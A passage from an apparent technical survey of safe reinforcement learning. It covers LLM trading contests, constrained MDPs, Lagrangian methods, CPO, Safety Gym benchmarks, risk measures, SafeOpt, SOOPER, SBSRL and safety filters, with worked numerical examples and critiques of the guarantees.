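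Trading costs had a large effect on the results. Qwen3 Max paid $1,654 in fees. If its final balance is net of those fees, they took about 43% of its profit before fees. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331, while Claude Sonnet made only 38 trades. Nof1 reported that in early runs the models traded too often and took small gains that the fees wiped out. An agent trained on past prices without trading costs would probably learn the same habit, as the flat-fee agents in Abbade and Costa's experiments partly did.

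The ranking is a poor measure of skill. Protos reports that on 27 October both Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had doubled their money. A week later Qwen3 Max was up 22% and DeepSeek 5%, so the results would have been very different if the contest had ended a week earlier.

A later round, season 1.5, moved to US technology stocks and ended in December 2025. Eight models competed in four two-week contests, each starting every contest with $10,000. The contests tested trading on a variety of signals, trading defensively, reacting to competitors and using high leverage. According to the ThinkAdvisor article, only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital, or roughly $107,000 of $320,000. Under the same instructions, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades in one contest and Alibaba's Qwen placed 1,418.

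ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports Azhang's announcement that Grok 4.20 had won with an average gain of 12% and a profit in all four contests. If so, the other seven models had only two profitable results out of 28 and lost about 40% of their money. The contests covered similar stocks over the same short period, so Grok's four profits are not four independent successes. Nof1 was preparing a second season in 2026, in which the models would be able to search the web, use more data and think for longer before trading.

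The models in Alpha Arena were not trained on their trades. The experiment can look like one in learning because the models observe their results and can respond to them, but their parameters stayed the same throughout. None of them had first practiced in simulation, as RBC describes for Aiden. The losses therefore show what it can cost to deploy an untested policy, rather than the cost of exploration. A model that lost 60% of its account gained no lasting skill. An agent that did learn from its own trades would need to make far more of them.

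## Budgets for harm during learning

An agent that learns from its own trades or collisions needs a limit on the harm it does while learning. Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong works badly, because the designer has to choose the size of the penalty before knowing how much reward the agent could gain by being careless.

### Why a penalty is a poor safeguard

Suppose a warehouse robot loses 5 points for each shelf it knocks. A shortcut through a narrow aisle causes one knock per trip and saves enough time to earn only 4 points in extra deliveries, so the robot stays out of the aisle. If the operator then raises the reward for deliveries by half, the shortcut earns 6 points, and the robot will take it and knock a shelf on every trip, even though nobody has decided that shelves matter less.

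Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that there is no formula for turning a safety requirement into the right penalty, so a designer can check a penalty only by training an agent with it. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't limit the harm the agent does while learning it.

The range between a penalty that is too small and one that is too large can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, but the safe zone was narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1 for leaving the zone, the robot ran the circle and committed a huge number of violations. With a penalty of 5, it stayed in the zone but never learned to earn any reward. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani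 and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with harm subtracted from reward ended up within the harm limit on seven of eight easy tasks, but on only two of the eight hardest.

### Counting harm separately

The standard alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which keeps reward and harm apart:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

J_r is the policy's expected total reward, J_c is its expected constraint cost, and d is the safety budget. A designer can also set several budgets, say one for collisions and another for overheated motors. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the constraint cost, and d is 25, so up to 2.5% of the agent's steps may be unsafe on average.

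Extra reward can no longer justify exceeding the budget, but the agent also has no reason to stay far below it. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that most safety requirements have a threshold below which reducing the harm further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. This argument is reasonable for brushing against a vase but much less so for injuring someone.

Critics object that somebody still has to write down what counts as harm, and any harm left off the list has no limit. Ray and colleagues reply that a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. They add that agents can learn costs from human judgements, just as they can learn rewards. Learning costs this way makes the list easier to write, but it doesn't protect anyone from a hazard the designers forgot.

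### Raising the price of harm

Lagrangian methods, the most common way to train within a budget, combine the two quantities again, with a penalty that changes during training:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr)$$

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation". The agent improves its policy at the current price, the algorithm measures the harm, and the price changes:

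$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(\hat{J}_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

Here Ĵ_c is the average cost measured over recent episodes, and α sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose a robot has a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, α is 0.01 and the penalty λ starts at zero. For simplicity, suppose also that for a given λ the robot settles on a policy that averages 60 − 50λ unsafe steps per episode. This average equals the budget when λ is 0.7, but the algorithm has to find that value by trial and error.

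| Update | Price before | Measured cost | Over budget by | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 33.75 | 8.75 | 0.6125 |

After three updates the robot still averages 29 unsafe steps. If each update uses 30 episodes, the robot has taken about 4,100 unsafe steps by then, 1,800 more than the budget allows.

The penalty for harm can rise only when the measured harm exceeds the budget, d. Because the penalty starts at zero, the method has to exceed the budget to learn how large the penalty should be. That is fine in a simulator but defeats the purpose on a real machine. If the harm is an injury, the natural budget is zero, and every increase in the penalty requires at least one injury. Ray and colleagues concede more broadly that standard algorithms that neither build a model of the environment nor keep old experience must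 keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

Starting with a high penalty for harm avoids the early violations. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting penalty of 1,000 on two simple tasks, and the agents stayed within the limit but earned much less reward. A high starting penalty doesn't prevent violations permanently, because the penalty falls while the agent behaves safely, and the agent may then learn a new skill that lets it earn more reward by causing harm. In one experiment, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run and its measured harm jumped.

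If the penalty weight λ changes too fast, the robot's level of harm swings above and below the budget. With α at 0.03 in the example, λ jumps from 0 to 1.05 and the robot becomes needlessly cautious, with 7.5 unsafe steps per episode. The weight then drops to 0.525, and unsafe steps rise to about 34 per episode, which is over budget again. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute such swings to λ being a running sum of past violations, which makes it lag behind the current policy. An earlier remedy, PID control, also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of the disturbances that the changing policy causes, along with a temporary budget that starts at the agent's current level of harm and tightens towards d. This smooths training but,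 by design, allows violations at the start.

### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every intermediate policy within the budget. It runs the current policy for some episodes and uses them to predict how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost at or below d. The new policy must also stay inside a *trust region*, which limits how far its action probabilities can move from the old ones. CPO recalculates how heavily to weigh cost against reward at every update instead of keeping a running total. If no small change would bring the policy back within the budget, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

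If the algorithm could solve this problem exactly, the new policy would satisfy

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε_c is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any one state. The last term is the amount by which one update could exceed the budget. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε_c at 0.1, it comes to 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so in this case the bound doesn't rule out any possible outcome.

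In practice, CPO's safety depends on predictions that contain errors. The algorithm assumes that cost changes linearly with the policy's parameters, which is only roughly true. It also estimates the current cost from a limited number of episodes. If the cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 30 and the algorithm averages 30 episodes, the standard error is about 5.5. A policy with a true average cost of 30 will then appear to meet a budget of 25 nearly one time in five.

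Achiam and colleagues therefore added a margin by increasing the cost whenever a learned model predicted that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. In their simulations, CPO stayed close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overcorrected or undercorrected.

### Safety Gym and later benchmarks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a set of simulated environments for measuring how well agents respect safety limits while they train. A simple point robot, a car or a four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Ray and colleagues tested CPO and two Lagrangian methods on all 18 tasks with safety limits. One of the Lagrangian methods used PPO, and the other used TRPO, an older algorithm with a trust region. The scores below are relative to PPO with no budget:

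| Algorithm | Reward | Final policy's harm above budget | Harm over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no budget | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess harm. The Lagrangian methods ended up almost within the budget but lost two thirds or more of the reward. This contradicts the 2017 result, and a rival's bias is an unlikely explanation because Achiam helped write both papers. The comparison left out CPO's learned warning of unsafe states, which had cancelled most of its errors in 2017. This omission probably explains only part of the difference, because CPO had nearly met its limits in 2017 even without the warning.

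The last column matters most for safe exploration, and a good final policy can hide a bad score there. In CRAX, PPO with an ordinary Lagrangian produced final policies within the budget on 23 of 24 tasks, the best record of the seven safety methods, though it earned little reward. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the same kind of method was over its limit during training, on two other simulated tasks:

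| Algorithm | Car pushing a box | Race car reaching goals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary Lagrangian | 68% | 81% |
| PPO, PID | 62% | 72% |
| PPO, Zhang and colleagues' method | 42% | 47% |
| TRPO, ordinary Lagrangian | 55% | 64% |
| TRPO, Zhang and colleagues' method | 29% | 34% |

The tasks differ from those in CRAX, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, an algorithm with one of the best records for safe final policies exceeded its limit for most of its training here, and even the best method in the table did so for more than a quarter of its training. Zhang and colleagues advertise a reduction in violations of up to 74%. That figure matches the best setting in a sensitivity test on the race car, but in their main comparison on the same task, the reduction relative to PID was about 35%.

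Some measures of harm during training also let good periods cancel bad ones. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) subtracts the amounts below the limit from the amounts above it over the whole run, and counts only a positive total as a violation. An agent that is 10 over the limit for 100 episodes and then 10 under it for another 100 would score zero. Ray and colleagues admit a similar weakness in their own measure, the average harm per step over all of training, which can be the same for a steady run and one that swings widely.

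### What an average hides

Even an agent that met its budget at every update could do serious damage. If each episode carries a 1% chance of a loss of 100, the expected loss per episode is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which meets a budget of 1 just as a certain loss of 1 would. Over 100 episodes, the chance of at least one loss of 100 is 63%.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its limit applies to expected cost, not to every run. The paper proves that, with high probability, the limit holds in all training episodes at once. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the limit in each episode is still on an average.

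Some algorithms aim to keep every episode within the budget by showing the agent how much is left. Tomilin and colleagues tested one of these, PPOSauté, on 24 tasks. Its final policies met the easier goal of staying within the budget on average in only 6 of them.

Designers can also limit something other than the average. A *per-step constraint* limits the cost of each action. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that the total cost C reaches some level:

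$$P(C \ge C_{\max}) \le p$$

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 2% of episodes.

For a robot arm plugging in a cable, the natural limit is on the force at each step. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that the robot must not exert more than 5 newtons on a cable. Suppose the arm pushes with 3 newtons for 999 steps and 60 newtons for one. A per-step limit forbids the 60-newton push, which may break the cable even though the average force is only about 3.06 newtons.

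With noisy sensors, an engineer may have to settle for a chance constraint, such as allowing the peak force to exceed 5 newtons in at most 1% of episodes. This constraint counts peaks of 6 and 60 newtons as equal violations, whereas the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the peak force, which is its average over the worst episodes, also takes into account how large the peaks are.

Per-step constraints are harder to train with because the right penalty for harm can differ from one state to another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to set a separate penalty for each state. Training oscillated on the paper's eight tasks with the usual update rule, and a modified rule made it steadier and reduced violations. Good behaviour at each step also doesn't guarantee that the agent meets a budget. *Stochastic Decision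 Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used eight tasks designed for budgets to test a method that relies on per-step signals. The method greatly reduced harm overall, but on one task a version with a fixed setting either missed the budget or lost most of its reward.

In trading, losses can build up over many small steps. Suppose policy A loses $20,000 on 5% of days and policy B loses $100,000 on 1% of days, with no losses on other days. Under both policies, the losses come from orders that lose $10,000 each.

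| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected daily loss of at most $1,000 | Met ($1,000) | Met ($1,000) |
| No order loses more than $10,000 | Met | Met |
| At most a 2% chance of losing over $10,000 in a day | Broken (5%) | Met (1%) |
| Average loss on the worst 2% of days of at most $30,000 | Met ($20,000) | Broken ($50,000) |

The chance constraint rejects A and accepts B, although B loses five times as much on its bad days, enough to wipe out a $100,000 account in one day. Only CVaR shows that B's losses are larger, and whether it does depends on the fraction of days it averages over. Over the worst 5% of days, both policies lose an average of $20,000 a day.

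CVaR is also hard to measure from experience. B has a 55% chance of making no losses in 60 trading days, and it would then look perfectly safe on every row of the table. A Lagrangian method that relied on those 60 days would lower its penalty on risk or leave it at zero. To detect B's risk before its first bad day, the agent needs an estimate of harm that doesn't come from its own losses, such as one from a simulator or from a deliberately pessimistic model like the one Wendl and colleagues use to decide when the cautious policy should take over.

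## Expanding outward from behaviour known to be safe

If similar behaviour has similar results (the smoothness assumption), an agent can estimate the danger of new behaviour before it causes any harm. Several algorithms use this to start from behaviour that an engineer already trusts and extend it a little at a time. They aim never to exceed a safety budget, unlike Lagrangian methods, which have to exceed it to find the right penalty. The proofs for these algorithms depend on knowing how quickly results can change as behaviour changes, and engineers rarely know this.

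### One certified step at a time

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a system's settings through a series of trials. A setting might be how strongly a drone's controller corrects position errors. Each trial of a setting x gives a noisy measurement of its performance f(x), and the setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting to start from and a limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how steeply f can rise or fall.

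Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the algorithm in full. At step t it computes a lower bound ℓ_t(x) on the performance of each setting and uses these bounds to enlarge the safe set S:

$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \left\{ x' : \ell_t(x) - L\, d(x, x') \ge h \right\}$$

Here d(x, x') is the distance between two settings. Suppose the setting 1.0 has a margin of at least 0.6 above the threshold, and the slope is at most L = 2. Moving 0.3 away can reduce the margin by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so every setting from 0.7 to 1.3 is safe. The algorithm might then try 1.3. If the margin there is at least 0.4, it can go another 0.2, to 1.5. If the margin at 1.5 is 0.1, it can go at most another 0.05. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, and none crosses the threshold as long as the bounds and L are right.

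The lower bound comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The standard deviation is small near settings the algorithm has tried and larger further away. The lower and upper bounds are

$$\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x), \qquad u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$$

where a larger β makes the algorithm more cautious. SafeOpt then looks for safe settings that might be the best, judging by their upper bounds, and for safe settings that would enlarge the safe set if they performed as well as their upper bounds allow. Out of all these, it tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds. The algorithm therefore uses the pessimistic bound to decide what is safe and the optimistic one to decide what is worth trying.

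If the bounds are valid, SafeOpt will with high probability avoid every unsafe setting and find the best setting it can reach safely. It can miss a better setting if unsafe ones lie between that setting and those it can reach. It also has to check settings on a grid, so it can tune only a few parameters at once. With 100 values for each parameter, two parameters give 10,000 settings to check and six give a trillion.

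Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, keep safety separate from performance and allow several safety limits at once. This suits a drone, whose controller may follow a path accurately but drive the motors too hard. They prove that the algorithm eventually explores everything it can certify as safe from its starting point, to within a chosen precision. They also used a version of SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that such versions have worked in practice, but point out that this one had no slope limit and fixed β at 2, so SafeOpt's safety proof did not apply to it.

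### When each action leads to the next

Each SafeOpt trial is a complete run, after which the system returns to its starting state. An agent that chooses one action after another must also avoid getting stuck, like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover in its crater. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* therefore extends SafeOpt's method of expansion by requiring the agent to certify as safe each new state, a route to it and a route back.

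Keeping a map of certified states and routes works on a small grid but quickly becomes unmanageable for a robot with many joints. Wendl and colleagues describe one extension to continuous states, but it still has to divide them into cells and needs someone to reset the system after every time step. Other methods replace the map with a cautious policy. Before each step, the agent checks that this policy could still take over afterwards.

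### A fallback policy and a running total

Wendl and colleagues take this approach in SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). SOOPER needs a fallback policy that stays within the harm budget from the start, even if it is slow or clumsy at the task. The researchers trained some fallback policies in simulation with SPiDR, which counts disagreement between simulators as harm. They trained others on recorded data, with a penalty for actions the data covered poorly.

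SOOPER also learns a model of how the real system behaves. For a state s and action a, the model predicts the next state and gives a standard deviation σ_n(s, a) for the prediction, where n is the number of the episode. SOOPER uses it to estimate the harm still to come if the agent takes action a now and the fallback policy makes every later decision:

$$Q_{c,n}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\Big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\lVert \sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\Big) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a\right]$$

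Here c is the cost of a step, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts as harm. Before each action, SOOPER adds this estimate to the harm already done in the episode. The learner may take its action only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{k} c(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{t}\, Q_{c,n}(s_t,a_t) < d$$

and otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget d is 5, the cost so far is 3, and the pessimistic estimate for the learner's proposed action is 2.4. The total of 5.4 exceeds the budget, so the fallback policy acts instead. The learner could take a gentler action with an estimate of 1.8, which would bring the total to 4.8.

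The rule works because, after every approved action, the fallback policy can still be expected to finish the episode within the budget. SOOPER can therefore switch to it if the learner next proposes something too risky. If SOOPER waited until the cost reached 5 before switching, the fallback policy would have to finish the episode without causing any further harm.

As the model improves, the same rule lets the agent do more. Suppose the estimate of 2.4 consists of 1.4 for expected harm and 1.0 for uncertainty. If data from similar situations later reduced the uncertainty penalty to 0.4, the estimate would fall to 1.8. The agent could then take an action that SOOPER had previously blocked, even though the budget and the expected harm had not changed.

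### Planning in the learned model

The learner practises mostly inside the learned model, where unsafe actions do no harm. If an action would trigger the fallback policy in reality, the simulated episode ends and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have earned from that point.

Suppose that estimate is 6. Training favours a route that earns 9 without a takeover, but if the learner's best route without a takeover earns only 4, it does better to let the fallback policy take over. Because the safety limit affects training only through these early endings, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm is enough, with no Lagrange multiplier to adjust.

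SOOPER also adds an exploration bonus to the reward at each step:

$$(\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert \sigma_n(s,a)\rVert$$

The first weight encourages the agent to look for more reward among the policies it can already certify as safe. The second encourages it to collect data that would let it certify more policies, even where it expects little reward. This matters because the best policy may look unsafe at first, and an agent that explored only for reward might never collect the data to show that it is safe. Some earlier methods expanded the safe set in a separate phase that ignored reward, so they could perform very badly until that phase ended.

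Planning adds a bonus for uncertainty, which can draw the learner towards unfamiliar situations. The safety check counts the same uncertainty as harm, and the learner can enter those situations on the real system only if they pass the check.

### What Wendl and colleagues prove

The proofs assume that random disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve. The system's behaviour, reward and cost must change no faster than known Lipschitz constants allow. The behaviour must also have a known bound B on its *RKHS norm*, which roughly measures how strongly a function varies compared with the variation expected under the Gaussian process. The fallback policy must stay within the budget in every version of the system that is possible under the agent's initial model. Finally, the model must be *calibrated*, meaning that the system's true behaviour stays within the model's error bounds everywhere.

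Under these assumptions, the first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, where the designer chooses δ. As with the other budgets on expected cost, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit.

The second theorem bounds the regret over N episodes:

$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right)$$

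Γ is the most information that N log N observations could give about the system. The average regret per episode shrinks to zero if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. Γ grows this slowly for very smooth systems, in which a few observations reveal a lot about the rest, but the bound may be useless for rougher ones. The bound includes the reward lost while learning, unlike guarantees that cover only the final policy.

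The proof also specifies the weight λ on uncertainty, and this weight can be very large. One of its factors is γ(1 + √m)/(1 − γ), where m is the number of quantities in the state. With γ at 0.99 and m at 7, this factor alone is about 361. A penalty this large might require the fallback policy to act almost all the time. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues instead tried different weights. When the task was to swing up a pole attached to a cart, the agent met the limit more consistently with larger weights but earned somewhat less reward.

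### Results in simulation and on a race car

The researchers first trained fallback policies in simulators with the wrong physical parameters, then let SOOPER learn in simulators with the right ones. On all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training and earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within it. In a separate test, SOOPER learned the cart-and-pole task from small greyscale images and again met the budget.

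Other tests show how much the fallback policy contributes. When Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target in a navigation task, agents that learned from scratch failed to master it within 200 episodes. SOOPER did much better by starting from a policy trained on the larger target. Another agent started from the same policy but used simple braking as its fallback. It stayed within the budget but learned more slowly. In two tasks, the researchers also removed the early endings from the simulated practice. The agent then kept incurring high costs, because its training no longer discouraged takeovers.

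The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car with the same kind of collision cost as in the SPiDR tests. The car received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Driving out of the arena also counted as harm. The fallback policy came from a simulator, and the team repeated learning with five random seeds. SOOPER ended up earning about twice the fallback policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. It also met the limit in a second version where the fallback policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

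This is good evidence that the method can work on a fast machine with delayed controls and measurements. But the published results are averages over five runs, which could hide a run or episode that exceeded the limit. The car also had to return to a starting position between episodes, and Wendl and colleagues describe learning without such resets as an open problem.

### Checking a policy in many possible worlds

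*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL) does not use a takeover rule. The algorithm draws M versions of the system's behaviour from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f^{m}) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \ldots, M$$

Here f^m is one sampled version, and Δ is a safety margin that allows for the difference between the real system and the closest sample. As data accumulate, the model's error bounds narrow and the algorithm adjusts the samples to fit within them, so it can accept more policies.

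SBSRL also requires each new policy to visit situations that are uncertain enough to be informative. If the policy with the highest expected reward already does this, the agent does no extra exploration. Once no safe policy meets the requirement, the agent has little left to learn from safe policies, so it stops exploring and uses the best one. The paper proves that exploration stops after a finite number of episodes and that the final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent could reach by gradual changes without leaving the safe set. As in SafeOpt, there may be a better policy on the other side of an unsafe gap.

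The safety proof needs at least one sample to be close to the real system, which can take a huge number of samples:

$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\left(1 - \exp\left(-m_x\left(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi\right)\right)\right)}$$

Here m_x is the number of quantities in the state, B is the bound on the norm, and φ is larger when the closest sample has to be more accurate. For a cart with a pole, which has four such quantities, the formula requires nearly 490,000 samples when B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 5%, while the actual experiment used 30.

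According to the paper, this is a worst-case bound and far fewer samples are enough in practice. In the main cart-and-pole and pendulum experiments, the algorithm stayed safe in every episode, while a version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit on both tasks. But these experiments also used a quicker sampling method that the proof does not cover.

On the same kind of race car, SBSRL used five neural networks instead of the Gaussian process. Over 75 episodes and three random seeds, it earned more reward than the policy it started from and stayed within a budget that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. In simulated tests, SBSRL also stayed within the budget and earned more reward than SOOPER. Four researchers worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

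### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that the agent never enter an unsafe state during training. All the agent's data come from a *behaviour policy*, which the method assumes will stay among safe states. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn which ones work better.

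The agent estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, then shifts the behaviour policy π_b towards more valuable actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here a larger λ keeps the new policy closer to the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time, and the agent estimates that B is worth 3 more than A. With λ = 1, the new policy chooses B about 17% of the time, and with λ = 0.5, about 80%. Even if all the data came from safe behaviour, the new policy may be unsafe if B is safe only when taken rarely, or if its high value is an estimation error.

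Lim and colleagues tested the method only on FrozenLake, a small grid with holes, and CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. On CartPole it performed well in several versions of the task, often tilting the pole less than other methods that earned similar rewards. It did poorly when the actions were continuous and the agent had to learn the behaviour policy from recorded data. They attribute this to errors in the learned copy of that policy. They acknowledge that in practice they allow a small probability of reaching unsafe states.

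Unlike SOOPER, this method never tests its improved policy while collecting data. This makes data collection safer, but the agent cannot find out whether behaviour just beyond the old policy's range is safe too. An operator who wants to use the improved policy must still run it for the first time on the real system.

### How safe are the guarantees?

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the calculated value of β with a rule of thumb, typically 2, 3 or 4. They tested this practice by generating 100 artificial functions and drawing 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With β fixed at 2, the true function fell outside the error bounds in 27% of cases on average. The rate varied widely between functions, so the rule of thumb may be harmless in one application and fail most of the time in another, and an engineer may not know which case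 applies.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function and counted the runs with at least one unsafe trial:

| How β was set | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from the correct norm | 0 |
| Calculated from a norm of 2.5 (the correct value was 10) | 1,338 |

The calculated versions aimed to keep failures to at most 1% of runs, or about 100. The proof holds when its assumptions are true, but one wrong constant led to more than 13 times the allowed number of failures.

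Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no practical way to derive an upper bound on the RKHS norm from what they know about a machine. Nor can they choose a very large bound, because the algorithm may then be unable to certify any new settings as safe. The slope limit involves the same trade-off. In the earlier example, if the engineer assumes a slope of 2 but the true slope is 4, a setting 0.3 away could be 0.6 below the threshold. If the engineer assumes a slope of 20, the algorithm can move only 0.03 at a time.

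Their alternative, LoSBO, does not use the norm in its safety check. It needs only the slope limit L and a limit E on the measurement error. After measuring a performance of y at a setting x, it certifies every setting x' for which

$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

If a measurement shows a margin of 0.7 with an error of at most 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.6, and with a slope of at most 2 the algorithm can safely move 0.3. If both limits are right, the move is certain to be safe, not just likely to be. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so its errors can slow learning but can't make a trial unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, although it did well in their simulations.

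*PACSBO* (2024) replies that slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that estimating a slope limit is hard. It estimates the norm from data instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) makes the same objection and adds a safety proof for an algorithm that uses its estimated norm. Fiedler and colleagues had already rejected estimating the slope from trials, because those trials would also have to be safe. Estimating the norm seems to have the same problem, since measurements inside the safe region cannot reveal a sudden drop just outside it without a further assumption. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) still argues that a guarantee based on a norm bound cannot ensure safety in practice.

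The slope limit seems easier to defend than a bound on the RKHS norm. An engineer who knows a motor's strength can often say how much difference a small change in its command could make, but has no similar way to judge an RKHS norm. Both choices still require prior knowledge, however, and a slope limit can be wrong, as noted in the reply.

Trading shows how hard these limits can be to set. Suppose a trader will accept an impact cost of up to $16,000 per order in a stock that trades $100 million a day with 2% daily volatility. By the square-root law, a $1 million order costs about $2,000, which leaves a margin of $14,000. For orders up to $4 million, each extra dollar adds at most 0.6 cents of impact cost, so the trader could safely increase the order by $2.3 million. But unrelated price movements over an hour typically change the result of a $1 million order by about $7,800, and there is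 no firm limit on how large they can be. This violates LoSBO's assumption that noise is bounded. The added cost per dollar may also change if other traders notice the larger orders.

SOOPER and SBSRL both assume a known norm bound, so the criticism applies to them too. Their neural-network versions depart further from the proofs because they estimate uncertainty from how much several networks' predictions differ. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, especially in unfamiliar situations. The SBSRL paper states that its neural version does not inherit the Gaussian-process theorems. The case for using these versions on a robot therefore rests on experiments and on the quality of the fallback policy. The fallback policy is the easier of the two to check, because an engineer can test it on its own before learning begins.

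## Filters that override unsafe actions

In SOOPER, a fallback policy takes over completely when the learner's next action looks too risky. Often a smaller change would be enough. A robot that is approaching a wall slightly too fast only has to slow down, and it can keep moving in roughly the direction the learner chose. A safety filter makes corrections of this kind. At each step the learner proposes an action a, the filter checks it, and the robot carries out the nearest acceptable action:

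$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2$$

Here 𝒜_safe(s) is the set of acceptable actions in state s. If the proposed action is in the set, the filter doesn't change it. A cap on the size of a trading agent's orders is a very simple filter of this type.

The check doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it protects a random policy as well as a good one. The difficulty is determining which actions are acceptable before learning starts. An action can be unacceptable even if the next state is harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff, where the car has to brake long before it reaches the edge. A filter therefore has to keep the system out of every state from which it can no longer avoid harm. Engineers can identify those states in several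 ways, each of which requires different knowledge in advance.

### Shields computed from written rules

A *shield* is a filter that a computer derives from explicit rules and a simplified model of the environment, both supplied by an engineer. The rules are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "the tank never overflows". The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real system might do.

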